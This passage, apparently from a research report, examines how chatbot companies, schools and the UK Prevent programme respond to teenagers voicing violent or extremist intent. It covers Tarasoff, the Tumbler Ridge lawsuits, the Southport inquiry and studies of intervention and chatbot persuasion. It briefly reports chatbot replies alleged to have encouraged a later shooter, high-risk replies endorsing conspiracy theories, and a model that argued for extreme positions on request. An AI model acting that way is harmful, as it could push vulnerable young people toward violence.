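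How sure the company has to be that the danger is real depends on whom it would tell. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that telling a particular person prevents the harm. Let *r* be the damage from a false alarm, as a fraction of the damage from the harm itself. Telling that person does more good than harm on average when *p* × *q* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *r*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *r* / (*q* + *r*).

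Suppose a mistaken report to the police does one-hundredth as much damage as an attack. If the police always prevented the attack, the company should report any case with more than about a 1% chance of being real. If they prevented only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to about 9%. In the earlier example, about 7% of the cases reviewers forwarded were real, so whether the company should report them depends on how often the police would prevent an attack. Suggesting a helpline needs much less certainty. If an unnecessary suggestion does one ten-thousandth as much damage as an attack, and a warranted one prevents harm one time in a hundred, the threshold is again about 1%.

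Nobody has measured these quantities for chatbots, and the formula leaves out the moral objection that the teenager harmed by a false alarm is not the person the report protects. But it does show that a company cannot set a sensible threshold without knowing what the recipient will do with the report.

### When the danger is at home

Suppose a 16-year-old girl writes that her father beats her, that she wishes he were dead, and that she has thought about killing him. A reviewer who focused on the threat would see a named target and perhaps a method. An alert to her father would tell him that she has been talking about him. Even a vague message that she seemed distressed could lead him to search her phone.

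The extremism can also come from the home. A father who taught his son to hate refugees may approve of the opinions that an alert reports. DLA Piper's lawyers raise a similar point about C-34's age limit for social media when they ask whether the law will respect children's autonomy where a parent or home is not safe.

These cases do not justify leaving parents out in general. Police in New Zealand worked with the family of the teenager who had posted white supremacist threats. Children blackmailed by online groups often hide it from their parents out of shame, and an alert may be the only way the parents find out. If a teenager doesn't want his parents to know, that is therefore weak evidence that the parents are dangerous.

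The teenager's own messages about home are better evidence, and OpenAI's reviewers already read the surrounding conversation. Before sending an alert, they could check the chats for signs of violence, threats or extremist views at home. If they find any, the alert should go to another adult or a child protection service. A teenager could exploit this by inventing an abusive father, but a professional who receives the alert instead can look into the claim, so the lie would gain him little.

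A parent can act on an alert that a child may be in danger and needs a calm conversation, without learning the child's views on religion, sex or his parents. OpenAI's promise to share only what a parent needs for the teenager's safety is therefore a sound rule. It is harder to follow when the concern is a planned attack, because a parent who isn't told about the plan won't know to check the house for weapons.

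### A therapist's duty and a company's

Therapists have faced the same question for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they released him after questioning. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

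In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or by the standards of the profession should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The psychologist in the case had told the police, but this did not protect the victim.

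On 7 December 2026, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. According to Bot Mutiny, it argued that it has no special duty to act, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens "a readily identifiable person". The plaintiffs include victims, their relatives and the province of British Columbia. The victims and relatives accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Thirty new plaintiffs had brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

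The company's argument has some force. A therapist accepts a patient, meets him in person and can ask about his past, his moods and whether he owns a gun. Courts can judge a therapist's decision against what a competent colleague would have done. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, most of whom it has never assessed, and no profession has yet agreed on how to judge danger from a chat log. If a user describes a shooting without naming a place, there may also be nobody to warn. And a company's poor rule exposes thousands of people to the police, rather than the one patient exposed by a therapist's mistake.

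In other respects the company is better placed to act than a therapist, or bears more responsibility. It has a complete record of what the user wrote, while a therapist works from notes and memory. OpenAI's reviewers had looked at this account and judged it serious enough to close, so the company cannot argue that it overlooked the chats among millions of others. The chatbot also took part in the conversation, and if the plaintiffs can show that its replies encouraged the user, the closer comparison would be with a therapist who had made the patient worse. OpenAI denies the plaintiffs' version of events and accuses them of quoting selectively.

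The *Tarasoff* duty also fits some cases badly even for therapists. The girl who writes that she wants to kill her violent father has clearly identified her intended victim, but warning him could put her in greater danger. Unlike a rigid duty to warn the target, a duty to protect people allows a call to a child protection service instead.

Patients commonly learn at the start of therapy that their therapist may break confidentiality to prevent serious harm. Teenagers who confide in a chatbot may not know that a stranger could read the conversation. It would be fairer to explain this briefly when they open an account and remind them when a conversation turns to violence. These warnings might also make some of them stop talking, including a few whom a reviewer could have helped.

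*B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports British Columbia's argument that one phone call to the Canadian police could have prevented the tragedy. A call might have worked, but the police would have had to keep the user from attacking for eight months or more based on some chats, and Poddar went free within hours of a psychologist's warning. The public may soon be able to judge those chats better. On 3 December a federal judge refused to seal them in full and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, the US privacy law it relied on, applies to ChatGPT.

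## What happens when a young person is referred to a school or prevention programme?

When police in England and Wales hear about a worrying teenager who has not broken the law, they may handle the report through Prevent, the government's programme for stopping people from being drawn into terrorism. In the United States, many schools have their own teams that judge how serious a pupil's threat is. Both systems were in use long before chatbots became common, and they rely heavily on adults who know the child.

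### From the referral form to the Channel panel

Suppose a teacher hears a 14-year-old boy praising a mass murderer. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) sets out what should happen next. The teacher takes the concern to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. If they still think the boy may be at risk of supporting terrorism or becoming involved in it, the school sends the police a national referral form. The law requires schools, councils, health services, prisons and the police to help prevent people from being drawn into terrorism, but anyone can make a referral, including a parent or a friend. A referral does not give the boy a criminal record.

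After a referral, specialist police officers assess the young person using a standard framework that covers how susceptible they are to radicalisation and how likely they are to commit or support terrorism. The officers can close the case, suggest another service such as mental health care, or send it to a Channel panel. The local council chairs the panel, whose members can include police officers, teachers, social workers and health staff. England and Wales have 159 of these panels, according to *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, which audits government spending.

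If the panel adopts the case, it offers a support plan, which may include mentoring, religious guidance or help with education and careers. The plan is voluntary, and because the boy is under 18, a parent or guardian must consent to it. If the family refuses, the police still manage any risk he poses, and they can run the case themselves with help from other agencies.

### How many referrals lead to support

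Prevent received 10,293 referrals about 9,957 people in the year to September 2025, the highest number since records began in 2015. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports that this was 39% more than in the previous 12 months. ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025* reports that panels discussed 2,159 cases and adopted 1,810, and that 56% of the people in adopted cases consented to support. Children aged 11 to 15 were the largest age group, with 36% of referrals and 37% of adopted cases.

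The most detailed figures on children, for the year to March 2025, come from *Children referred to the Prevent programme* (2026), a report by the Children's Commissioner, the official who represents children's interests in England.

| Stage | All ages, year to September 2025 | Under-18s, year to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 10,293 | 4,715 |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 2,159 (21%) | about 990 (21%) |
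| Adopted by Channel | 1,810 (18%) | about 850 (18%) |
| Consented to support | about 1,010 (10%) | about 500 (10–11%) |

The last figure for under-18s is an estimate, because the Commissioner's figures on consent are hard to interpret. She reports that 62% of children and 38% of adults gave consent. Those numbers add up to 100, so they may be the shares of consenting cases that involved children and adults, rather than the rate at which each group agreed. Either way, about one in ten referrals of children led to support.

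The Home Office has announced an edition of *Individuals referred to Prevent* for the year to March 2026, but it does not appear to have come out as of early December 2026.

Channel's workload has grown faster than the number of referrals. Bro Radio's *Record number of referrals to counter terror programme as cases surge* reports that Channel took on 18% of referrals in the year to September 2025, up from about one in ten a year earlier. There were also many more referrals, so panels must have adopted more than twice as many cases. The National Audit Office found that panels were discussing more borderline cases, which increased the risk that a child would get help in one council area and not in another. It also found little justification for the Home Office's recent underspending on Prevent. Merrick's (2026) *Home Office halves counter-terrorism Prevent cash for councils* reports that, according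 to the Audit Office's figures, the department halved the money it gives councils for the programme while leaving part of its own budget unspent.

### Referrals that go back to the school

Of the 4,715 referrals of children, 79% closed before any panel discussed them. This alone does not show that the system is failing, because teachers are supposed to report doubtful cases. If the police sent nearly every referral to a panel, teachers would probably be reporting too few cases. But the treatment of one group suggests that the system was also turning away children whom professionals had good reason to worry about.

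In 71% of the referrals, the child had no clear ideology. Only 14% of these referrals reached a panel, compared with 40% of those with a clear ideology. Panels were also somewhat less likely to adopt the cases without one. Overall, Channel adopted about 11% of children without a clear ideology and 37% of those with one. The children without a clear ideology included 336 recorded as fascinated by extreme violence or mass casualty attacks. A teenager who admired the Columbine killers but had no interest in politics would probably be in this group.

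Almost 60% of the referrals came from schools, colleges and other places of education. At least 65% of these cases went back to education when they closed, and 93% of those had not been discussed by a panel. In roughly 1,700 cases a year, therefore, a school asked for help and the case was returned without a panel having considered it.

The records do not show what happened to these children afterwards. They list only one destination for each closed case, even if the police contacted several services. "Referred back" may mean only that an officer asked the school to keep supporting the pupil and to refer him again if it was still worried. The Commissioner's staff interviewed six professionals, one adult and one child who had been through Prevent, which is too few to show how common any experience is. One safeguarding lead said a case was closed within about three days. Another member of school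 staff said a referral was rejected without explanation.

Schools and other bodies refer some children more than once. Among children still under 18 in March 2025, they had referred 1,136 at least twice since 2016, and 187 at least three times. Of 166 third or later referrals since January 2023, 61% did not reach a panel. Some of these children had already been through Channel and the police were handling others directly, but in 57 cases officers decided that the concern had nothing to do with terrorism. The officers may well have been right, but it is less clear who was then responsible for these children.

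The count leaves out anyone who had turned 18 by March 2025, including the best-known child to be referred three times, who murdered three girls in Southport.

### Three referrals before the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old attacked a children's dance class in Southport with a knife. He killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine, and injured ten other people, eight of them children. Prevent had received a referral about him in 2019 and two more in 2021, prompted by his interest in terrorist attacks and school shootings. Each time, the police closed the case without sending it to a Channel panel.

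Mahmood's statement to Parliament as home secretary, *The Southport Inquiry* (April 2026), said that officers had considered the Southport attacker unsuitable for Channel because he had no fixed ideology. The guidance at the time did not require one. Officers had also considered his three referrals separately rather than together. An earlier review had found that they had enough information to send him to the next stage, according to the BBC's *Record referrals to Prevent anti-terror programme* (2025).

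Prevent was one of many services that dealt with the Southport attacker. Police answered five calls to his home, and on another occasion found him with a knife in public. A court convicted him of a violent assault, and he had contact with social workers, mental health staff and a youth offending team. The government set up the Southport Inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge. Its first report, published on 13 April 2026, concluded that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Fulford's most important finding was that no organisation or group of organisations took responsibility for the risk the attacker posed.

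The law firm Mills & Reeve's *Southport Inquiry Phase 1 report published* (2026) summarises the other main failures. Agencies lost information or failed to pass it on, and the school often had the best record of a meeting. Professionals put his behaviour down to his autism. Nobody properly examined his online activity, although it gave the clearest signs of his preoccupation with violence. His parents set no boundaries, let weapons be delivered to the house and kept crucial information from the authorities in the days before the attack. Mahmood told Parliament that the parents knew how dangerous he was but did not co-operate.

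The parents' conduct shows a weakness in any safeguard that relies on telling a parent. A chatbot alert would have told them about a danger they already knew of and were not reporting. Such parents are probably rare, but agencies should not have treated the family's silence as reassuring.

The inquiry's main criticism is that once several agencies had recorded knives, an assault and an obsession with killing, one of them should have been in charge of keeping track of this boy. That criticism holds even though nobody could have predicted from the 2019 referral that he would attack a dance class five years later. Prevent has handled more than 66,000 referrals since 2015, and very few of those people have gone on to kill anyone.

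### The inquiry's recommendations on internet use

The Southport Inquiry made 67 recommendations. Those on young people's internet use mostly concern what adults should find out and how they should respond. The Home Office's *Government Response to Phase 1 of the Southport Inquiry* (2026) lists the recommendations with the government's plans.

The inquiry's most important recommendation for Prevent is that, where online behaviour is part of the concern, officers should not normally close a case until they have taken reasonable steps to examine that behaviour. The inquiry also asked for a review of whether officers have the technical tools to do so. The police are considering checking the online presence of everyone referred to Prevent, including those whose cases would currently close at the first stage, but they need legal approval.

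Schools should have better systems for filtering and monitoring what pupils do online. From September 2027, school inspectors will check that schools have reviewed these systems in the past year. The inquiry told Lancashire's county council to review how its children's services deal with online harm, including the use of VPNs to get around age checks. It also asked ministers to consider letting senior coroners and public inquiries obtain a killer's social media records through Ofcom. Ofcom can currently help coroners only with the accounts of a child who has died.

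Other recommendations would help the teachers who make referrals. The police should normally tell them when a case closes and give them feedback. Agencies should give particular weight to a school's warnings, because teachers often see more of a child than any other professional does. A chatbot company may see more of what the child writes, but it doesn't see how the child behaves with other children.

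The government accepted all the recommendations addressed to it. It has also announced a ban on social media for under-16s and restrictions on "romantic companion" chatbots for under-18s, both due in spring 2027. The chatbot restrictions would not affect a boy who uses a general-purpose chatbot to talk about killing, but a planned new offence may make more difference to him. Mahmood said no existing crime covered planning an attack without an ideology, so ministers intend to make planning a mass casualty attack illegal whatever the motive. Police who received a chat log containing such a plan would then have a clearer power to act.

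### The second phase and Lord Anderson's review

The inquiry's second phase began on 8 July 2026. According to Landmark Chambers' *Phase 2 of the Southport Inquiry Begins* (2026), it is examining how the authorities identify and manage people fixated on violence, the internet's role, how well current laws and systems work, and the sale of knives. Barlow's *Families hope second phase of Southport inquiry will bring change* (2026) reported that two weeks of seminar-style hearings would start on 8 September. According to Merrick's *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (2026), the inquiry heard in October that councils need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they don't have to decide first whether someone is a potential terrorist.

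In November the inquiry questioned the social media company X about a video of a bishop being stabbed, which the attacker had watched shortly before he set out. Brahde (2026), in *Violent video watched by Southport killer still on X*, reported that adults in Britain could still see the video behind a warning, and that X's witness said it did not break the platform's rules. Fulford's final report is due in spring 2027.

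His inquiry followed a review of Prevent by Lord Anderson, a barrister who was then its interim independent commissioner. Anderson (2025) examined the Southport case and that of Ali Harbi Ali, who had also come to Prevent's attention before he murdered the MP Sir David Amess. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson's 'Lessons for Prevent' report* (2026) accepted all of Anderson's recommendations.

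Anderson argued that Prevent should stay open to people fascinated by extreme violence, and the Home Office now tells staff that "a clear identifiable ideology is not mandatory" for a referral. A senior officer must approve closing the case of anyone referred more than once. Anderson also wanted the government to explore connecting Prevent to a wider system for protecting children and preventing violence. This could mean a single "big front door", where a local team receives every worrying case and decides which service should take it.

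The Children's Commissioner supports that idea and wants the local child protection team to receive the cases. Laurence Taylor, a senior counter-terrorism officer in London, has argued that Prevent is the wrong place for people who have mental health problems and no ideology. Anderson recommended keeping these cases in Prevent while the government explored a wider system, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The case for moving them is that Channel's mentors are often experts in an ideology, and a boy without one needs a different kind of help. The main risk is that local services may have nothing to offer him either, and may also send the referral back to the school.

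The government has tested one way to prevent this. In April 2025, nine councils began holding monthly meetings about people who had left Prevent but still posed a risk of violence or showed a worrying interest in it. The meetings considered about 50 cases in a year and led to minimum standards for handing cases to other services. By comparison, roughly 3,700 referrals of children closed without a panel in the year to March 2025, although most of those children probably did not need such close attention.

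### School threat assessment in the United States

American school threat assessment teams assess whether a pupil is likely to carry out a threat against someone, whatever the motive, whereas Prevent assesses whether a person may be drawn into terrorism. A boy with no ideology therefore falls within a school team's remit as much as a neo-Nazi does.

The best-studied method is the Virginia guidelines, which the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues developed at the University of Virginia. A team usually includes the head or deputy head, a police officer who works with the school, and a psychologist, counsellor or social worker. Like the teams in Florida, they sort threats into transient and substantive ones, depending on whether the pupil has a lasting intention to hurt someone.

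For example, if a classmate reported that Ben, the boy who lost his place in the football team, was going to hurt the boy who replaced him, the deputy head would talk to both boys and any witnesses. She would write down exactly what Ben had said and ask him what he meant. If Ben said he had been furious, took back the threat and apologised, the team could treat it as transient and end the matter with a talk or a minor punishment.

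If Ben stood by the threat, or if the team was in doubt, the team would treat it as substantive. Staff would protect the other boy and warn him and his parents. A threat to hit him would count as serious, and a threat to kill him or use a weapon as very serious. In a very serious case, the psychologist would assess Ben, the police officer would investigate, and the team would write a safety plan and later check whether it was working. The plan might also deal with the football team and the friends who had dropped Ben.

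Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) tested the method in *A Randomized Controlled Study of the Virginia Student Threat Assessment Guidelines*. They randomly assigned 40 schools either to use the guidelines or to carry on as before, then compared what happened to 201 pupils who made threats. Compared with pupils in the other schools, those in schools using the guidelines had about four times the odds of receiving counselling and about two and a half times the odds of a meeting with parents. They had about a third of the odds of a long suspension and about an eighth of the odds of a transfer to another school.

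Odds ratios can make differences sound larger than they are. If, to use an invented figure, 25 in 100 pupils who made threats received counselling at schools without the guidelines, odds four times as high would mean 57 in 100 at schools that used them. That is still a big difference, and the guidelines probably caused it, because schools were randomly assigned to use them.

The trial measured how schools responded, not whether anyone got hurt. Serious attacks are so rare that a trial with 201 pupils could not have shown whether the guidelines prevent them. The result still suggests that schools can take threats seriously while excluding fewer pupils, which matters because teachers can no longer watch or help a pupil who has been excluded. Cornell helped to design the guidelines, so a trial by an independent team would be valuable.

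Later research looked at whether teams sort threats well. In 2013 Virginia became the first state to require threat assessment teams in its public schools. *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,865 cases from 785 of those schools. Pupils whose threats the teams classed as serious had about 12 times the odds of trying to carry them out. Few pupils tried, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 30. Teams were also much more likely to class a threat as serious if the pupil had a weapon. This is sensible, but it means the classification partly reflects how far the pupil had already gone towards carrying out the threat.

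Virginia's result is consistent with the much larger Florida data. In both states the teams could talk to the pupil, and those conversations strongly influenced their judgement.

### What a chatbot company's referral would add

British police may soon receive more referrals from technology companies. In its reply to Anderson, the Home Office says it is working directly with these companies to find people online who are at risk of engaging with illegal terrorist content, and to refer them to Prevent before they commit an offence. It does not say whether chatbot companies are involved. The scheme may also miss many children without a clear ideology, because "illegal terrorist content" describes Islamic State videos better than private conversations about school shootings.

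A referral from a chatbot company could show the police what a boy had been writing online. Nobody properly examined this in the Southport case. If he had asked the chatbot for practical help with an attack, the company might be the only one to know.

A chatbot company that refers a young person might not know who they are. A school's referral comes with a name, an address, a date of birth and a parent's telephone number, whereas a company may have an email address, a rough location and a guess that the user is under 18. The police would have to identify the young person before assessing them, and might need a court order to get more data. The police could also find that the account belonged to an older sister, or that the young person lived abroad.

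Even if the officer had identified the right boy, they would know little about his life offline and would have to ask the school, where staff might be hearing of the problem for the first time.

The number of referrals also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots had two million teenage users in England and Wales and that companies referred one in a thousand of them each year. That would add 2,000 referrals, an increase of more than 40% on the 4,715 in the Commissioner's data. If most of these teenagers had no clear ideology and the police treated them as they treat similar children today, about 280 of the 2,000 would reach a panel.

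Closed cases would be the hardest part of referrals from chatbot companies. When the police close a school's referral, the school still sees the pupil every day and can refer him again, but when they close a company's referral, there may be no adult to hand the child back to. The company might also have shut his account and so see nothing more. Before sending large numbers of referrals, companies and the police would need to agree who looks after a child whose case does not qualify for Prevent, which has not been agreed even for schools.

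A company's records would be easier to use if a school had already referred the boy. The police could then ask the company for his chats, with his family's consent or under a legal order. They would know whose account it was, and people who knew him could help them interpret the chats. If he had been referred several times before, the chats might also show whether he was getting worse, which nobody worked out in the Southport case. This would intrude on a child's private conversations, but only where someone who knew him was already worried.

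It would not help a boy whose teachers, friends and parents have noticed nothing. The company's report may be the only one the police receive about him, and they would need a quick way to find his school.

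## Which interventions with young people work?

If the police do find the boy's school and a Channel panel accepts his case, he might get a mentor, a place in a discussion group or visits from a social worker. The argument for referring him depends largely on that help doing some good, and researchers have very little evidence on whether it does.

Lewis and colleagues published their review of such programmes in December 2025. They looked for studies of secondary and tertiary programmes, such as Channel, that worked with people aged 19 or under outside the criminal justice system. The searches found almost 21,000 records, and 29 studies qualified. All 29 contained lessons about running a programme, but only one had a design strong enough to test whether a programme worked.

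### The one test of effectiveness

Kolbe's 2019 study followed 113 teenagers, aged 13 to 18 at the start, in an unnamed East African city. Community leaders and programme staff thought they might join the jihadist armed group al-Shabaab. The programme offered them all group activities five or six days a week, including trips, classes on religion, job training and a support group. To graduate, they had to attend 50 sessions in three months. Sixty also had a weekly home visit from a social worker, who dealt with whatever was keeping them from attending, helped them get other services and mediated in family quarrels.

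Nine months after the programme, 2 of the 60 teenagers with home visits had joined an armed group (3.3%), compared with 8 of the 50 who had only the group sessions and could still be traced (16%). If the visits caused the whole difference, they kept about one in eight of the teenagers who received them from joining.

Lewis and colleagues express this as an odds ratio. The odds of joining were 2 to 58 with home visits and 8 to 42 without, which gives a ratio of 0.181, or odds about 82% lower with visits. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.0366 to 0.8963, so the benefit could be very large or negligible. If 16 in 100 teenagers would join without visits, fewer than 1 in 100 would join with them at the lower end of that range, and nearly 15 in 100 at the upper end.

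The result also depends on very few people. If 3 teenagers with home visits had joined instead of 2, the difference would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A bigger problem is that the teenagers were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The money for social workers arrived after the first of four intakes had started and ran out before the last, so only the second and third intakes got the visits. Al-Shabaab may have recruited less actively in those months, or the programme's staff may have been better at their jobs. Comparing these intakes with one before and one after gives some protection against a steady trend, but not against a temporary change. Lewis and colleagues rated the risk of bias as serious, mainly because the study did not adjust for other differences between the groups.

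Everyone in the study had access to the group sessions, so the study cannot show whether those sessions helped. At most, it suggests that adding home visits helps. Kolbe also warned that the result might be specific to that place and time. Recruitment by an armed group in a city is a very different danger from the one facing a boy who watches videos of massacres alone in his bedroom. Still, the study followed adolescents and counted how many joined an armed group, and hardly any other research on prevention does both.

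### Mentoring, school projects and inoculation

Other programmes in the review worked with adolescents but had no comparison group, or measured something other than extremism.

| Programme | Participants | What the researchers studied | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE II mentoring, Kenya | Mostly aged 14 to 24 | Resilience to extremism, in surveys of 254 mentees midway and 93 at the end | No comparison group |
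| Think Project, Wales (pilot) | Aged 14 to 16, excluded from mainstream school | Opinions of the seven who came to the last session | Very small, no comparison group |
| Tolerance Project, Sweden | Aged 14 and 15 | How staff ran it, from interviews and observation | No measure of whether pupils changed |
| Youth ambassadors, Uzbekistan | Aged 15 and over | Attendance of 142 young people | Groups not randomly assigned, extremism not measured |

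STRIVE II paired young people with mentors from their own communities, and its evaluators reported "remarkable, positive effects" on the mentees' lives. The mentees may well have benefited, but some young people lose interest in extremism as they get older or find work. The evaluation had no comparison group of similar young people without mentors, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the mentoring.

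The Think Project ran eight weekly half-day sessions on subjects such as identity, migration and extremism for pupils who had expressed racist views. A youth worker from a Muslim background and a white Welsh colleague led the sessions, so the pupils spent weeks with someone from a group that far-right propaganda had taught them to fear. In the Swedish project, which had about ten sessions over a school year, pupils with intolerant views debated with more tolerant classmates. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been tested in a way that could show whether the sessions changed pupils' views.

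In the Uzbek experiment, organisers expected young ambassadors to persuade marginalised teenagers to keep attending a programme, but attendance did not improve. The programme lasted only two weeks and some ambassadors may have lacked motivation, so the result doesn't rule out the approach.

Most school programmes are primary prevention, because they teach whole classes. Lewis and colleagues left these out, partly because another team had already reviewed them and partly because the programmes often aim to change things that are only indirectly connected to radicalisation. A lesson might make pupils more open to other cultures without affecting the one pupil who is planning an attack.

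Inoculation falls outside the review for the same reason. It means warning people about a manipulative argument before they encounter it, usually with a weakened example and a rebuttal. A teacher might show a class how a recruiter flatters lonely teenagers and ask the pupils to spot the trick. The obvious outcome to measure is whether pupils recognise or reject the argument afterwards, but that would not show whether any of them became less likely to commit violence.

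### How programmes win young people's trust

Lewis and colleagues found much more evidence about how to run a programme than about whether programmes work. The evidence comes mostly from interviews. Researchers spoke to staff and other professionals in 23 of the 29 studies, and to participants in ten. Staff can describe what gets a teenager to take part, but they are less able to judge whether he would have attacked anyone without their help.

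Programmes had difficulty reaching the right people. Staff of the Tolerance Project struggled to recruit the pupils most at risk, and a "hard core" refused to take part in the Dutch Forsa programme, which supports people who want to leave extremist circles. STRIVE II used ten criteria to choose mentees and accepted only 53% of the young people whom local contacts put forward. Some community workers in the UK deliberately kept cases away from Prevent because they believed they could help without making the young person feel like a suspect.

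Sixteen studies described trust between the young person and the practitioner as crucial. Building it took a long time, and an Australian evaluation suggested counting it as a milestone in its own right. Practitioners gained trust by being reliable, listening without judging, and sometimes letting the young person lead the first sessions. Some programmes match mentors and clients by religion or background, but a mismatch can also be useful, as the Think Project shows. Opinions were divided on employing former extremists, who have credibility but may have kept some of their old views.

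Practical help mattered as well. Programmes helped with housing, drove clients to appointments and taught them to organise their days. A chatbot can do none of this, however well it replies to a boy's grievance, though it could help him write to a college or find a bus.

Practitioners reported that families could keep a young person attending and tell staff how he was doing. Some parents distrusted any programme that involved the government or police. In England, social workers who visited with the police or a Channel coordinator found that more families accepted support. When parents held extremist views themselves, staff turned to other relatives or worked with the child at school, which some parents also considered less shameful than a clinic.

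Thirteen studies discussed the police. Many programmes relied on officers to help assess risk, but practitioners feared that reporting clients to the police would destroy their trust. The best remedy they had found was to tell clients at the start which statements would have to be reported, because a client who finds out only afterwards may never disclose anything again.

None of the established case management programmes, which give each person an individual plan and review it over time, was designed specifically for young people. Hardly any research has compared how programmes work with children, older adolescents and adults. A teenager may therefore receive support designed mainly for men in their thirties, adapted by whoever is working with him.

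### Harms

Programmes can also cause harm. In one Australian case, police raided a person's home for drugs, partly to gain leverage over him after he had refused to join a programme. A practitioner thought the raid had probably traumatised the household. In Canada, some parents let clinicians assess their children only because youth protection services had left them no choice. Young people in Kenya and their families felt they had to join programmes to avoid looking like a threat. These programmes were nominally voluntary, as Channel is.

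Selecting participants can also do harm. According to the Swedish study, teachers asked to identify future extremists among 14-year-olds will pick many who would never have become extremists. A boy who learns why he was chosen may feel that the school has labelled him a future extremist. Staff in the Netherlands worried that clients would come to depend on support that went on for too long.

These reports do not show how common such harms are. Researchers would need a comparison group here too, because a teenager who becomes more bitter during a programme might have done so anyway. Lewis and colleagues stress that the lack of evidence for these programmes is no reason to think arresting young people works better, since evidence on programmes run through the criminal justice system is just as weak.

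### Can a chatbot change someone's mind?

In two experiments that Costello, Pennycook and Rand published in 2024, adults who believed a conspiracy theory became much less convinced of it after discussing it with a language model. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations (psychologists usually call 0.8 large), and the drop was still there two months later. Their 2026 paper, *Just the Facts*, tries to explain this surprising result.

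The new work consisted of two experiments with 2,193 American adults. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence for it, and the model summed up the belief in a sentence. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with the model. In the second experiment, some people talked to the model about an unrelated subject instead, to check whether ratings would have fallen anyway.

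The team then removed possible causes one at a time. The effect persisted when the model announced beforehand that it would try to change people's minds, when the exchange was presented as a debate, when the model only informed people instead of trying to persuade them, and when its answers were half as long. It also persisted when people received a single personalised message instead of a conversation. Only telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments substantially weakened the effect. An analysis of the conversations also found that larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, stories or appeals to empathy.

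This seems to contradict the practitioners, who mostly put the relationship first and try to understand a young person's thinking before they dispute it. The two findings may be compatible, because they concern different people and aims. Participants in the experiments had signed up for a paid survey and read the model's replies to the end. A mentor's first problem is that the teenager doesn't want to be in the room. Trust may get the teenager to listen, and facts may then change his mind. Nobody has tested that combination on adolescents.

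None of the participants was a minor. Their average age was 36 in the first experiment and 41 in the second. The second rating came immediately after the conversation. The researchers also excluded anyone who took part on a phone, which is how many teenagers would talk to a chatbot. The same three people ran the 2024 and 2026 experiments, so a replication by an independent team would be more convincing.

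The outcome measured was belief in a conspiracy theory, not support for violence. The two are connected, since endorsing or introducing such a theory was the most common fault in the high-risk replies that ISD collected. A chatbot could use facts to show a boy that refugees do not get everything handed to them. But the belief that someone deserves to be hurt is a moral judgement, and statistics cannot refute it. Facts would help even less with a boy who admires the Columbine killers, because he may have no false theory to correct.

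Chatbots' ability to persuade can also be used to promote extreme views. Kowal and colleagues, including Costello, Pennycook and Rand, found that Gemini 3 Pro would argue for almost any extreme position on request. That test did not measure whether the arguments convinced anyone. But if people respond mainly to what looks like relevant evidence, invented evidence might persuade them too.

### A chatbot for prevention workers

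Some researchers want to build chatbots specifically for prevention. Blasiak (2026), in *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, describes an Austrian research programme at the technical university TU Vienna that is doing this with organisations in violence prevention, youth work and deradicalisation. "P/CVE" stands for preventing and countering violent extremism. Two Austrian public research funders support it, one through a project called *Can AI Build Mental Immunity?*

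Blasiak argues that existing online measures are weak. Advertisements that steer people away from extremist material, or prompts that ask whether they really want to share a post, usually reach a person once. Organisers count the clicks, which show little about whether anyone went on to get help. A chatbot could talk to someone over several weeks and gradually encourage them to meet a counsellor. In mental health care, chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy have made some people more willing to seek help. The approach is largely untested in preventing extremism, and the Viennese project has published no results on whether it works.

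The single-message result from Costello and colleagues does not necessarily weaken the argument for long conversations. They measured belief, and their message replied to the reasons each person had just written, which an advertisement cannot do. Getting a frightened or suspicious person to meet a counsellor is a different task and may take more than one message.

In workshops and interviews in 2025, the practitioners all agreed that a chatbot should help people reach a human being, not replace one. They worried about who would run it, who would read the conversations, and what would happen if a user disclosed something serious. They warned that secret use would feel like surveillance. A user who thought he was writing to a person and later learned it was a program might never ask for help again. The American experiments are reassuring on this point, at least for adults, because people who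 knew the AI was trying to change their minds still changed them.

Practitioners also could not agree on how a prevention chatbot should work, because their organisations had no common rules for making first contact, assessing someone or passing a case on. A company cannot program a chatbot to hand a user over at the right moment if the people receiving the user disagree about when that is. Blasiak concludes that such chatbots should be limited to early, low-risk contact, with a reliable way to bring in a human. Not enough is known about whether long-term contact with a chatbot makes users dependent or weakens their trust in human help, and teenagers, who are still forming their identities, could be especially vulnerable to both.

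A general-purpose chatbot has an advantage over a specialised one because more teenagers are likely to use it. A boy who is curious about an extremist group is unlikely to download an app for people at risk of radicalisation, but he may already use ChatGPT for his homework. A general-purpose chatbot that disputes hateful claims as consistently as Claude did in ISD's tests would therefore reach many more teenagers, most of whom would never take part in a prevention programme.

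### Why good trials are rare

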